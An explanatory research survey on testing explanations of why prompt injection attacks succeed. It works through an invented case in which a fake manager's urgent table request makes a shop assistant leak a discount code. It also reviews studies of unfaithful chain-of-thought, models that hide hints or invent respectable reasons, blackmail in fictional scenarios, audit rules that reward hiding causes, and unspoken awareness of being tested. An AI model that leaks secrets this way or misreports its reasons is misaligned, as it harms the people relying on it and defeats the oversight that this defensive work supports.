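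The evidence in the log is also different. When an agent overlooks a film, a reader can find the omission by checking the table the agent was reading. But if an explanation says the target obeyed because the document looked official, nothing in the transcript would contradict it, even if it were false. A reader could therefore do well on Who&When and still be guessing why the attack succeeded.

Attack investigators can often rerun the target easily, so the model reading the transcript only has to suggest causes worth testing. A study by In and colleagues found that combining models from different families matched the experts' rankings better than running one model several times, with a score of 0.50 on the long logs against 0.44 for the best single model. For the document attack, a developer could pool suggestions from several different models and test each one.

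## Can the target model say why it failed?

A developer can also ask the target why it followed the instruction in the document. The target will nearly always give a reason, as a person would. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe the mental processes behind their choices, and that when asked for a reason, they offer a theory of what would plausibly lead anyone to choose that way. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None gave position as the reason, and almost all denied it when the researchers suggested it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) treats this work as essential background for studying what language models report about themselves.

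### Hints that models follow but don't mention

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models some multiple-choice examples in which the right answer always came first. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, the models then followed this pattern, but their explanations generally gave other reasons for the choice. These explanations were post-hoc rationalisations even when the models wrote them before their answers, because the examples had already influenced the choice. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, credit Turpin's study with drawing wide attention to the problem, though there had been earlier signs of it. In 2019, Camburu and colleagues got models to contradict their own explanations by making an inconsequential change to the prompt.

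Experiments like Turpin's work because the researchers introduce the cause themselves. They ask a question once without a hint and once with one. If the answer changes to the hinted option, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers only have to check whether the model mentions the hint. Later studies have mostly checked the *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. Developers now train some models, known as reasoning models, to write long chains of thought.

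According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Yanda Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that when a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 39%. Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions. In the 10,276 runs where a written hint moved the model to the hinted answer, a judge model classified the chain of thought as acknowledging the hint 69.7% of the time. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

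Acknowledgment rates varied little with model size but a lot with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged 79% of the hints attributed to a stolen answer key, 54% of those attributed to a Stanford professor, and 36% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. The professor hint is the closest match to our official-looking document, since both rely on apparent authority.

These percentages depend on how they were measured. A second way of classifying the same reasoning gave 82.6% overall instead of 69.7%, and 97% for the professor instead of 54%. The second method accepted any passage that matched certain phrases, so a model could pass by mentioning the professor and then presenting the answer as its own finding. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost double its score in Chen's study. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints.

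Young also ran a keyword search on the reasoning and the final answers separately. Signs of the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in what they tell the user. But the answers may omit the hint because the models were told to select an option, not to explain themselves, and a short answer to a quiz question leaves out most things. Either way, a developer who wants to know what influenced a model should read its reasoning as well as its answer.

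In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) did ask for an explanation. They gave three open-weight reasoning models requests such as listing the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and the models almost always included Einstein. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the model's chain of thought telling it to leave Einstein out. Some versions gave a mild reason, that propagandists had co-opted his name, and others gave an extreme one, hatred of humans. Einstein disappeared from most of the lists, and the researchers asked the model why it hadn't mentioned him.

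| Model | Disclosed the mild reason | Disclosed the monstrous reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35% | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 71% | 18% |

When the models didn't disclose the inserted reason, they typically invented a respectable one, such as a wish to cover a range of fields.

DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate for the mild reason may be much too low. Hao and colleagues appear to have asked the question after every run, including the 44% of DeepSeek-R1's mild-reason runs in which the expected name was still on the list. If all its disclosures came from the other 56%, the true rate would be about 63%. The same correction barely changes the rates for the monstrous reason. The models also didn't write the inserted sentence themselves, and they might be better at reporting reasoning they did produce. A faithful explanation should still have mentioned the sentence, because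 it caused the omission.

Young's models acknowledged the stolen answer key more often than any other hint, which suggests that models don't always hide what is embarrassing. This may be consistent with the result from Hao's team, because Young looked at reasoning and Hao's team looked at replies to a user. A model might write freely about breaking a rule while it is thinking, but leave it out of its reply when someone asks.

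These experiments all plant something odd, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for rationalisation in ordinary factual questions. It tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of mirror-image questions, such as whether A is south of B and whether B is south of A, where one answer has to be yes and the other no. When asked whether a river in India was south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash said no in 198 of 200 runs. In one of those runs, it correctly argued that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina is in the southern. When the question was reversed, it still said no in 126 of 200 runs, once arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument looks plausible to someone who hasn't seen the other.

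Arcuschin's team counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model was at least 50 percentage points more accurate on one version than on the other and its errors matched a general lean towards yes or no. The rate of unfaithful pairs ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers caution that the wording of a question might change which facts a model recalls, and those facts might then change the answer. The reasoning would then be inconsistent but not made up afterwards. The test also catches only explanations that lead to a contradiction, so a model that gives the right answer for an unstated reason would pass.

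### Scoring an explanation by what it predicts

Hint experiments can show that an explanation left something out, but not how much a reader learns from the rest of it. *Counterfactual simulatability* is the degree to which an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. Mayne and colleagues, whose definition of faithfulness rests on this idea, turned it into a score. An observer sees a question, the model's answer and a slightly different question, then predicts how the model will answer the second one. The observer makes this prediction both with and without the model's explanation of its first answer. The *normalised simulatability gain* is

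$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

where $A_{\text{with}}$ and $A_{\text{without}}$ are the observer's accuracy with and without the explanation.

Suppose an observer has to predict whether a target will obey each of 100 altered documents. The observer gets 70 right without the target's explanation and 79 right with it. The explanation has cut the observer's errors from 30 to 21, so the NSG is 9/30, or 30%. If the observer had got only 64 right with the explanation, the NSG would be −20%, and the developer would have been better off without the explanation.

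Mayne's team tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. The datasets covered subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover, income and moral dilemmas, and the questions in a pair usually differed in one or two features. Five models acted as observers. Every tested model's explanations raised the observers' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (an NSG of 11% to 37%), so the best explanations removed about a third of the observers' errors.

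Some of the remaining errors occur because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs, which no explanation could fully predict. For Gemma 3 27B, an observer who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have reached an NSG of 91%. The actual figure was 35%, so this randomness accounts for only a small part of the shortfall.

The averages also obscure misleading explanations. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction, and Mayne and colleagues call these highly misleading. The smallest models did worst, but the rate for frontier models was still around 7%.

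One of these cases was a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on. It explained that the numbers were equal, so it would follow "the principle of not taking active measures". The researchers then swapped the men and the women, and GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, which again killed the men. Anyone who had believed its explanation would have predicted that it would go straight on again. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same thing.

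The rest of the data doesn't show a general pattern of models covering up biases, as this one might appear to do. When models predicted income, their explanations were more likely to mislead if the second question changed the person's education or occupation, but changing sex, race or age made no difference. Mayne and colleagues conclude that most of the failures happen because complicated judgments are hard to put into words. That difficulty seems to depend on the subject. The average NSG was 43% for questions about diabetes and only 6% for the moral dilemmas.

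These explanations may help people less than they help models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more correct predictions out of 700 (an NSG of about 5%).

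Some participants abandoned a correct guess because of a detail in the explanation that sounded relevant but wasn't. The study is small, GPT-4 is an old model, and the extra confidence may have come partly from seeing each question a second time. Still, confidence rose much more than accuracy, which is what we'd expect if the explanations were more plausible than informative. A safety team reading a target model's account of its own failure is in much the same position as these participants.

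### Asking which change would have mattered

A developer can ask the target what change to the document would have made it refuse, which is more specific than asking why it failed. The developer can then make that change and check whether the target refuses.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models this kind of question. The tasks were simple predictions, such as whether a person of a given age and education earns more than $50,000 a year. The tasks had so few possible inputs that the researchers could run them all and map exactly where each model's answer changed.

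When the researchers asked for a change that would reverse the answer, the models nearly always gave one that worked, but it was usually far bigger than necessary. One task was to edit the description of a house so that the model would value it above $1.5 million. In 46% of cases, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset, with the most floors, bedrooms and bathrooms. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models mostly proposed changes that were too small to reverse the answer. On the income task, the share of changes that worked fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and tasks, the models found the smallest working change only 15% of the time.

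Both kinds of answer would be a problem in our document case. An answer that the target would have refused a short, plain document with no heading, signature or deadline is probably true, but it doesn't tell the developer which of those features mattered. An answer that it would have refused the original document with only the heading removed is much more useful but, if these results carry over, more likely to be wrong than right.

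The models didn't seem to treat the question as one about themselves. The researchers read 30 chains of thought from a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and found no explicit attempt by the model to predict its own answer. It often reasoned about some outside model whose rules it couldn't check. Telling it to predict its own behaviour step by step only raised the share of working changes from 21% to 23%.

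*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. Ten models edited film reviews and short passages to try to reverse their own verdicts on them. On the reviews, the smallest Llama model succeeded 4% of the time and the largest 89%. But almost any system that classifies reviews will change its verdict if "dull" becomes "engaging", so a model can succeed using general knowledge of film reviews, without any special knowledge of itself.

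A second result from this study better shows what can go wrong. In one condition, the models first listed words as responsible for their verdict and then changed only those words. For the largest Qwen model, the edits to reviews became smaller and overlapped more with the words that human annotators considered important, but the share of edits that reversed the model's verdict fell from 94% to 83%. The explanations had become more plausible but less faithful, and a reader without access to the model would have preferred them.

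### Does the model know something an outsider doesn't?

Even a useful self-explanation might be no better than an outsider's guess. Researchers test whether models have privileged access by comparing a model's self-reports with what an outsider can work out about it.

Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was better for all five families they tested, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. That is decent evidence of some privileged access, but the advantage is small, since the other model's explanation provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. Part of the advantage may come from the model's access to its own chain of thought. The Gemma models, which don't write one, had the smallest advantage, though it was still above zero.

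Other positive results come from models trained for the purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Its predictions were more accurate than those of a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained several models to explain Llama-3.1-8B, for example by describing what sort of text triggers a given pattern in its activations. Llama-3.1-8B generally learned to do this better than Qwen3-8B, and on most measures better than a Llama model almost nine times its size. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier version with different weights, did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B. The advantage seems to come from resembling the target internally, so a closely related model may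 have it too.

The experiment closest to a safety investigation is in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026). The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a second role, an "observer" that answers questions about what the model does in its normal role as an assistant. They trained the observer on questions whose answers they could check. Some of these questions were about edited inputs and were made with CHIVE, a procedure from Karvonen and colleagues. They then tested whether the observer could identify transcripts in which the assistant had flattered the user, lied under pressure or cheated on a coding task. The score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen bad transcript above a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

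Asking the assistant directly scored 0.776, compared with 0.828 for a more capable outside model that read the transcript and 0.907 for the trained observer. Without special training, this model was a less reliable source on its own misbehaviour than the outside model, which had only the transcript.

The researchers attribute part of the observer's lead to privileged access, because two larger outside models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647. But an outside model without that training scored 0.828, so the training may have suited the two larger models badly. The gap between the observer's 0.907 and that 0.828 is a safer estimate of its lead, though it mixes the effect of training with that of access. This lead also depended on the format, since the observer and the outside model did about equally well when both reasoned before answering. The observer also only had to detect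 bad behaviour, not explain what caused it.

Several experiments have found that models have no advantage in reporting on themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes one by Song and colleagues, who asked models to judge language, such as whether a sentence was grammatical. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities for the sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. Song's team also asked models about their temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is. As *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains, a model told to write a factual sentence generally reports a low temperature, whatever the real setting. Another model can guess just as well by reading the same text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, suggests that such apparent introspection may just be general reasoning about how such systems behave.

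Singh and colleagues re-examined two experiments that had seemed to show introspection. In the first, models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Singh's team found that a simple classifier that saw only the input words did at least as well. When the team changed the labels so that they could no longer be predicted from the input's meaning, the models did little better than always guessing the most common label.

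The second was a test by Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, in which Claude models sometimes detected that he had added a concept to their activations. Singh's team couldn't access the same model, so they used four open-weight ones and added a comparison. In some runs they used only the prompt to push the model towards a concept, without editing its activations. The models often reported tampering anyway. They could apparently detect something unusual, but couldn't identify whether it came from the prompt or from a change to their activations.

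These findings conflict less than they seem to. Most of the positive ones concern what a model will do, with the clearest coming from models trained for the task, while the negative ones mostly concern internal settings or states in models without that training. The researchers also define "introspection" differently. Singh and colleagues accept that Binder's model beat a well-informed outsider, but point out that it could have done so by running the hypothetical question through its own network and noting the result. They don't consider this introspection in the strong sense, which requires the model to represent its own states as such.

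The weaker ability would be enough to explain an attack. It would be very useful if a target could accurately simulate how it would have treated a different document. But the experiments on minimal changes showed that models not trained for this do it badly.

Training a model to reveal one kind of influence on its answers may not make it reveal others. Hase and Potts rewarded models for chains of thought that let another model predict how they would answer an altered question. The observing model's score for detecting the influence of planted hints rose by 35 points, but its accuracy on more general changes to the question rose by only 2. The improvement also did not carry over from hints in favour of an answer to hints against one. An attack that talks a target out of following a rule may be more like a hint against an answer.

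### When the question follows an attack

Most of this evidence comes from quiz questions and classification tasks, where a model picks one of a few answers and nobody is trying to manipulate it. An attacked agent may take dozens of steps, and the attacker's text is often still in its context when the developer asks what happened. If that text claimed to come from the IT department, the target can give that as its reason for obeying, whether or not the claim had any effect. Mayne and colleagues also leave open whether self-explanations stay as informative when a model has an incentive to misreport its reasons, as a target trained to appear safe might.

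The hint experiments allow a rough estimate of how much to infer when a target doesn't mention the official look. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the look contributed to the attack, and that the target mentions it 54% of the time when it did contribute, as Young's models did with the professor, and 10% of the time when it didn't. The probability that the look contributed then falls only to 34% if the target doesn't mention it, and rises to 84% if the target does.

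But the 10% is invented, and Young's study can't supply a real figure because it only examined runs in which the hint had changed the answer. An official look is an obvious thing to blame, so the target might mention it even when it made no difference. If it did so 40% of the time, a mention would raise the probability that the look mattered from 50% to only 57%.

A developer can improve on this by asking the target for predictions instead of reasons. The developer can check the answer to "Would you have obeyed without the heading?" by removing the heading and running the target again. It may help to ask within the original conversation, since Kalyvas and colleagues got the most faithful answers that way in 12 of 20 comparisons. The developer can also ask an unrelated model to explain the same failure. If both models cite the official look, the target may only be repeating what any reader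 would guess. The target's answer is more interesting if it cites something that nobody else thought of, such as a phrase halfway down the page, and the target obeys less often once the developer removes that phrase.

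## How can an explanation be tested by experiment?

Removing a phrase and running the target again is a small experiment. It works for any explanation, whether the attacker, the target or a model reading the transcript wrote it, because it tests only what the explanation predicts.

The developer first has to turn the explanation into a claim about one feature of the input, such as "the target obeyed because of the official-looking heading". The developer then removes only the heading from a copy of the document, runs the target many times on both versions (*resampling*), and compares how often it obeys. The reverse test adds the heading to a plain document that usually fails.

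If the rates differ as predicted, the developer should then use the explanation to predict the results of new cases, such as a different document with the same heading, because an explanation nearly always fits the case that suggested it. The developer should write these predictions down before running the new cases.

The CHIVE pipeline from Karvonen and colleagues automates such prompt edits and samples 30 responses to each version.

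### A worked example

Suppose a shop's AI assistant must not reveal a discount code. An attacker messages it, claims to be a manager, says the matter is urgent, and asks for a table. The assistant puts the code in the table, and the attacker reports that the attack worked because of the claim to be a manager.

To test this, the developer writes eight versions of the message, one for every combination of the three features, and collects 50 replies to each. These are the (invented) rates at which the code leaks:

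| Other features in the message | Without the table request | With the table request |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | 40% |
| Manager claim | 4% | 62% |
| Urgency | 4% | 42% |
| Manager claim and urgency | 6% | 64% |

Removing the manager claim from the full message lowers the leak rate from 64% to 42%, a drop of 22 points (95% interval about 3 to 41), so the effect is probably real but its size is very uncertain. Removing the table request lowers the rate by 58 points (about 43 to 73). The attacker named a real but smaller cause. If the developer had believed the report and taught the assistant to ignore people who claim to be managers, the code would still have leaked in about 42% of replies.

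Removing the urgency lowers the rate by only 2 points, but the interval for that comparison runs from −17 to 21, so the true effect could be large in either direction. Testing all the combinations gives a more precise estimate, because the developer can compare all 200 replies to urgent messages with all 200 replies to the others. The average leak rates are 29% and 27%, and the interval for the difference shrinks to between −5 and 9 points.

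A feature is *necessary* for an attack if the attack fails without it, and *sufficient* if the attack works with that feature alone. Both are matters of degree, because an attack may work only some of the time. The table request is close to necessary, since the code leaks at most 6% of the time without it, and partly sufficient, since the code leaks 40% of the time with the request alone. The manager claim is neither, since the code leaks only 4% of the time with the claim alone, and the attack often works without it.

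Yet the manager claim adds 22 points when the message also asks for a table. Two features *interact* when the effect of one depends on whether the other is present:

$$I = (p_{AC} - p_C) - (p_A - p_0)$$

$p_{AC}$ is the leak rate with both the manager claim and the table request, $p_A$ is the rate with only the manager claim, $p_C$ is the rate with only the table request, and $p_0$ is the rate with neither. The interaction is (62 − 40) − (4 − 2), or 20 points. A developer who tested the manager claim alone would have found an effect of 2 points and dismissed the attacker's explanation as false.

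Interactions also make it hard to measure how much each feature contributed. Separately removing the manager claim, the urgency and the table request lowers the leak rate by 22, 2 and 58 points. These add up to 82, but the full message raised the rate by only 62. The extra 20 points arise because the interaction between the manager claim and the table request is counted in both of their removals. A method devised by the economist Lloyd Shapley avoids this double counting by adding the features in every possible order and averaging the change each one makes. It assigns 12 points to the manager claim, 2 to the urgency and 48 to the table request, which add up to 62. *DAAF* (2026), a method for repairing AI agents, estimates the value of proposed edits in this way because some edits have an effect only in combination with others. These averages are useful for ranking causes, but a developer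 who wants to know what one fix would achieve should look at the removals.

Large interactions occur in real models too. *SameFact* (2026) varied the framing of a safety decision and the set of available choices, and measured how sensitive each model's first action was. For a Mistral model, changing the framing raised the sensitivity by about 25 points with one set of choices and lowered it by about 3 with the other, so the average effect of 11 points describes neither case.

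The developer still can't tell from the eight versions which feature of the table request matters. The assistant might neglect its rules whenever it has a format to fill in, in which case a request for a form should also make it leak the code. If only table requests do, both the explanation and the fix should be narrower.

### Did the edit change only one thing?

Deleting the table request also shortens the message and changes how it ends. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that every edit to a text has side effects like these, because changing a feature means changing some words. They swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing a sentence changed the answer almost as often, 14.1% of the time, so the first figure alone is not good evidence of gender bias.

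Their remedy is to compare the edit of interest with a paraphrase of the original prompt, which acts as a placebo because it changes about the same share of the text but keeps the meaning. They then test whether the real edit has a larger effect. When they applied this method to an earlier study that had reported that medical decisions were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests reached statistical significance. The method still found clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

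In the discount-code case, the developer could make a placebo edit by rewording an unrelated sentence or replacing the table request with an equally long request for a friendly tone. If placebo edits change the leak rate by a few points and removing the table request changes it by 58, message length is no longer a plausible explanation for the larger change.

A model can write the edits, but they need to be checked. *VoirDire* (2026) has a model rewrite texts to change one attribute, under instructions such as "keep every fact, number and name". It accepts only rewrites that meet preset constraints.

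*Walk the Talk?* (2025) points out that if researchers delete a person's race from a question, a model may still infer it from the person's name. Replacing the race with a different one is safer, because the model may then use the stated race instead of guessing. Likewise, if a developer deletes a sender's claim to be a manager, an assistant might still take the sender for one because of the message's tone. The developer could instead have the sender claim to be a customer.

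The developer also has to keep the judge, including its prompt, the same throughout. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) measured how often DeepSeek V3 gave harmful responses, using one judge model with 12 different judge prompts. The measured rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a spread larger than the effect of the manager claim. A simple program could check most replies by searching for the discount code, but many attacks have no such clear sign of success.

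### Unnatural edits and backup causes

Even an edit that changes only one thing can make the input so odd that the target reacts to the oddness. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in reasoning models that resort to blackmail in a fictional scenario. The researchers tried to deter the models by inserting sentences into the chain of thought, such as ones that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Sentences written by hand or copied from other runs had almost no effect. The researchers then resampled the model at the same point until the model itself produced a sentence with the intended meaning. These sentences had much larger effects, and in some cases the blackmail stopped entirely.

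The handwritten edits would have led a researcher to conclude that such thoughts don't matter. Editing documents could cause the opposite error. If deleting a heading leaves a visible gap, the target may treat the gap as suspicious, and the heading will seem more important than it was.

An edit may also have no effect because another cause is enough to produce the same behavior. Suppose the target obeys a document 60% of the time if it contains an official heading, an official signature, or both. If a document has both, removing only one doesn't change that rate, so a developer who tested them separately would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The developer would have to remove both to see the effect.

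Macar and colleagues found that when they removed an idea from a reasoning model's chain of thought, the model often wrote it again later. So they kept resampling until the idea no longer reappeared, then measured the effect on the final decision. Statements about self-preservation were easy to remove, and removing them hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. This is good evidence that what the models wrote about their own survival doesn't explain the blackmail, although a model could be motivated by self-preservation without writing it down.

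*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) examined the same question less carefully. Khanzadeh changed a GPT-4o agent's first reasoning step to contradict the original, then let the agent continue. The answer stayed essentially the same in about 77% of 30 runs, which Khanzadeh takes as proof that the written reasoning did not affect the answer. But the agent often noticed the contradiction and corrected it, so an unchanged answer is weak evidence that the original step had no effect on it.

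Part of a prompt can also keep affecting a model's answer after it has been removed. In another experiment, Macar's team gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint and selected reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint and had the model continue from different points in that reasoning. The more of the reasoning they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. A developer who removes a heading should therefore run the target again from the beginning, because any reasoning it wrote earlier may still reflect the heading.

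### Too few runs, and tests that can't fail

With 10 replies to each version instead of 50, the interval for the manager claim would run from about −21 to 65 points, too wide to show whether the claim helped the attack. Narrowing it to 10 points on either side would take about 180 replies per version, which requires little compute for a short message but a lot for an agent that works for hours. Testing many features also increases the risk of false positives. A developer who tests 20 irrelevant features and accepts any whose 95% interval excludes zero should expect to accept about one.

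More runs won't help if they all test the same favoured explanation, and an automated attacker's runs tend to do this. The attacker in our example would need to send a table request without the manager claim to learn that the claim contributed less than the table request.

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this habit with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason gave people in 1960. The player sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, such as 2, 4 and 6, and tries to discover the rule by proposing other triples and hearing whether they fit. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" and tries only triples like 8, 10 and 12 will always hear "yes", although the rule is just that the numbers increase.

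The models often behaved like that player, and those that proposed more triples that conflicted with their own guess tended to find the rule more often. Prompting them to look for counterexamples helped, and the average success rate rose from 42% to 56% among the six models that reasoned before answering. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge that a test that agrees with the current guess can still be useful, because it can expose a guess that is too broad. But an attacker's explanation is often too narrow, as it was here, since the code also leaked to people who didn't claim to be managers.

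Most of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones vary a lot. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) found confirmation effects of 42 and 43.5 percentage points in two GPT-5.6 models and no detectable effect in Claude Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. I wouldn't assume an explainer looks for evidence against its own explanation unless somebody has checked that model.

### Testing the explainers

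Researchers have used the same kinds of edits to measure how good models' explanations are. In *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*, Kong, Youssef and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o classify messages between industrial devices as normal or critical. The model received each message as a short string of six fields, such as the type of command and the time since the last message. In a second pass, it copied the fields that supported its decision and proposed one change that would reverse that decision.

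The researchers then ran the classifier again on edited messages. To test sufficiency, they kept only the cited fields, and the decision stayed the same in 95.64% of cases. To test necessity, they deleted the cited fields and kept the rest, and the decision flipped in 73.15% of cases. The change that GPT-4o itself proposed flipped the decision in only 23.43%. GPT-4o was much better at citing evidence for its decision than at proposing a change that would flip it. Models had similar trouble with minimal changes in the experiments by Mayne, Kearns and colleagues.

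The first two figures probably make the explanations look better than they are. With only six fields, keeping the several that an explanation cites preserves much of the message. Deletion also produces incomplete messages, which the classifier might treat differently regardless of which fields are missing. The flip rate was 95% for critical messages but only 44% for normal ones. Kong and colleagues didn't compare these results with those from deleting the same number of uncited fields, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from deleting the cited fields in particular.

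A harder test is to plant the cause and see whether the explainer finds it. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight statistical models to predict outcomes for stroke patients and made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw, such as predicting too little risk for a particular group of patients or reversing the effect of a known risk factor. GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times each, without being told which had flaws. It could submit data for invented patients and see the predictions, but it couldn't look inside the models.

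Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. It also listed about ten problems per run on the flawed models and about 17 on the clean ones. Across all the runs, 60% of the 1,089 listed problems that a program could check failed a test the researchers had set in advance.

Most of the reports that failed had some basis. In 63% of them, the model did on average roughly what Astra had reported, but the effect was below the threshold. In another 12%, the report was true for some patients. The researchers couldn't find the reported problem at all in the remaining 164, which make up 15% of all the reports they could check. They worked out this breakdown after seeing the results, and they set no minimum size for a problem to count as "real".

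For attacks, the order of the list may matter more than its length. When Astra found the planted flaw, it listed that flaw first in 68 of 69 runs. But it also listed problems in 21 of 24 runs on clean models, and the first problem passed the check in only six of them. If an attack has one dominant cause, a good explainer may well list it first. If the attack succeeded by luck, the explainer will probably still list something first, and the reader can't tell from the report which was the case.

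Attack investigators also face a harder task than Astra did. The stroke models took 25 named inputs and always gave the same prediction for the same inputs, the planted flaws were large, and the prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for. A script written for those three kinds found all 24 flaws. Free text doesn't come divided into named inputs, so an investigator first has to think of treating the table request as a feature.

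### Which causes should be checked?

A developer with a limited budget will tend to test the causes an explanation mentions. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this practice can reward a model for leaving causes out.

In their set-up, a model answers a question and rates the importance of each part of the input from 0 to 1. A checker edits some of those parts to see whether the answer changes, and penalises ratings that differ from the result. The model's expected score is

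$$U = -\sum_j \sigma_j\left[(p_j - \Delta_j)^2 + \frac{\Delta_j(1-\Delta_j)}{n}\right]$$

where $p_j$ is the model's rating of part $j$, $\Delta_j$ is the true share of edits to that part that change the answer, $n$ is the number of edits the checker tries, and $\sigma_j$ is how often the checker tests that part. The last term is there because a few edits give only a rough estimate, so even an honest rating loses some points.

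Suppose half of all edits to a part change the answer, and the checker tries three edits. An honest rating of 0.5 loses about 0.08 points on average each time the checker tests the part, while a rating of 0 loses about 0.33. But if the checker picks parts in proportion to their ratings, it never tests a part rated 0, so the dishonest rating loses no points.

A program that chose its ratings to maximise this score hid 37% of the parts. Adding a bonus for each reported part that the checker tested made the program exaggerate the importance of irrelevant parts instead. Reserving 10% of the checks for parts chosen regardless of their ratings made about 98% of the ratings truthful, without adding any checks.

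Zhang and colleagues also tested the two rules on five Qwen and DeepSeek models. When the prompt gave the expected reward for each report, the models nearly always hid everything under the first rule and told the truth when the checks didn't depend on the ratings. They adapted much less when the prompt described only the rule. These results give little reason to think that current models work out this trick on their own. I worry about training, because a model that developers reward through such an audit could learn the trick without reasoning about it.

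The remedy is worth adopting even if the explainer is honest. In the discount-code case, a developer who tested only what the attacker mentioned would have found a real 22-point effect and might have stopped there. Also testing one or two unmentioned features, chosen at random or from a fixed list, might reveal the effect of the table request. However, the checks in this study changed one part at a time, so they would miss a pair of causes when either is enough on its own.

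### When there is nothing clean to edit

Some explanations give a cause that isn't in the input. For example, if the attacker reports that the assistant leaked the code because it believed it was in a test, the developer can't test that explanation by deleting the belief from the message.

If the assistant wrote the belief down in its reasoning, the developer could remove those sentences, but the belief may remain. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to add type hints (labels that state what kind of data a piece of code handles) more often when a task looked like a test. They then resampled the reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of being tested. One model still used type hints 7 points more often in test-like tasks, and a smaller model used them 65.3 points more often. Because the researchers trained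 the models to behave this way, the result shows only that such behaviour can persist when the reasoning doesn't mention testing, not how common it is.

Models also commonly say nothing about being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) gave six open-weight models prompts from a test of honesty, and at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of awareness of being tested. A linear probe on the models' activations could partly separate test prompts from ordinary ones, but its score for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test.

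The developer can still edit the cues that might make the model believe it is being tested, such as a placeholder company name. This tests whether the cue affects the leak rate, not whether the belief does, because editing a cue also changes the text in ways unrelated to testing. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that probes that seem to detect awareness of being tested mostly respond to the structured format of benchmark questions. A change in the leak rate after an edit could likewise be a response to format.

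Using several unrelated cues would help. If a placeholder name, an unlikely date and a mention of a trial account all raise the leak rate, while equally odd details that don't suggest a test have no effect, the simplest explanation is that the target believes it is being tested. This is still an inference, and a developer can change the supposed belief without changing the message only by editing the target's activations.

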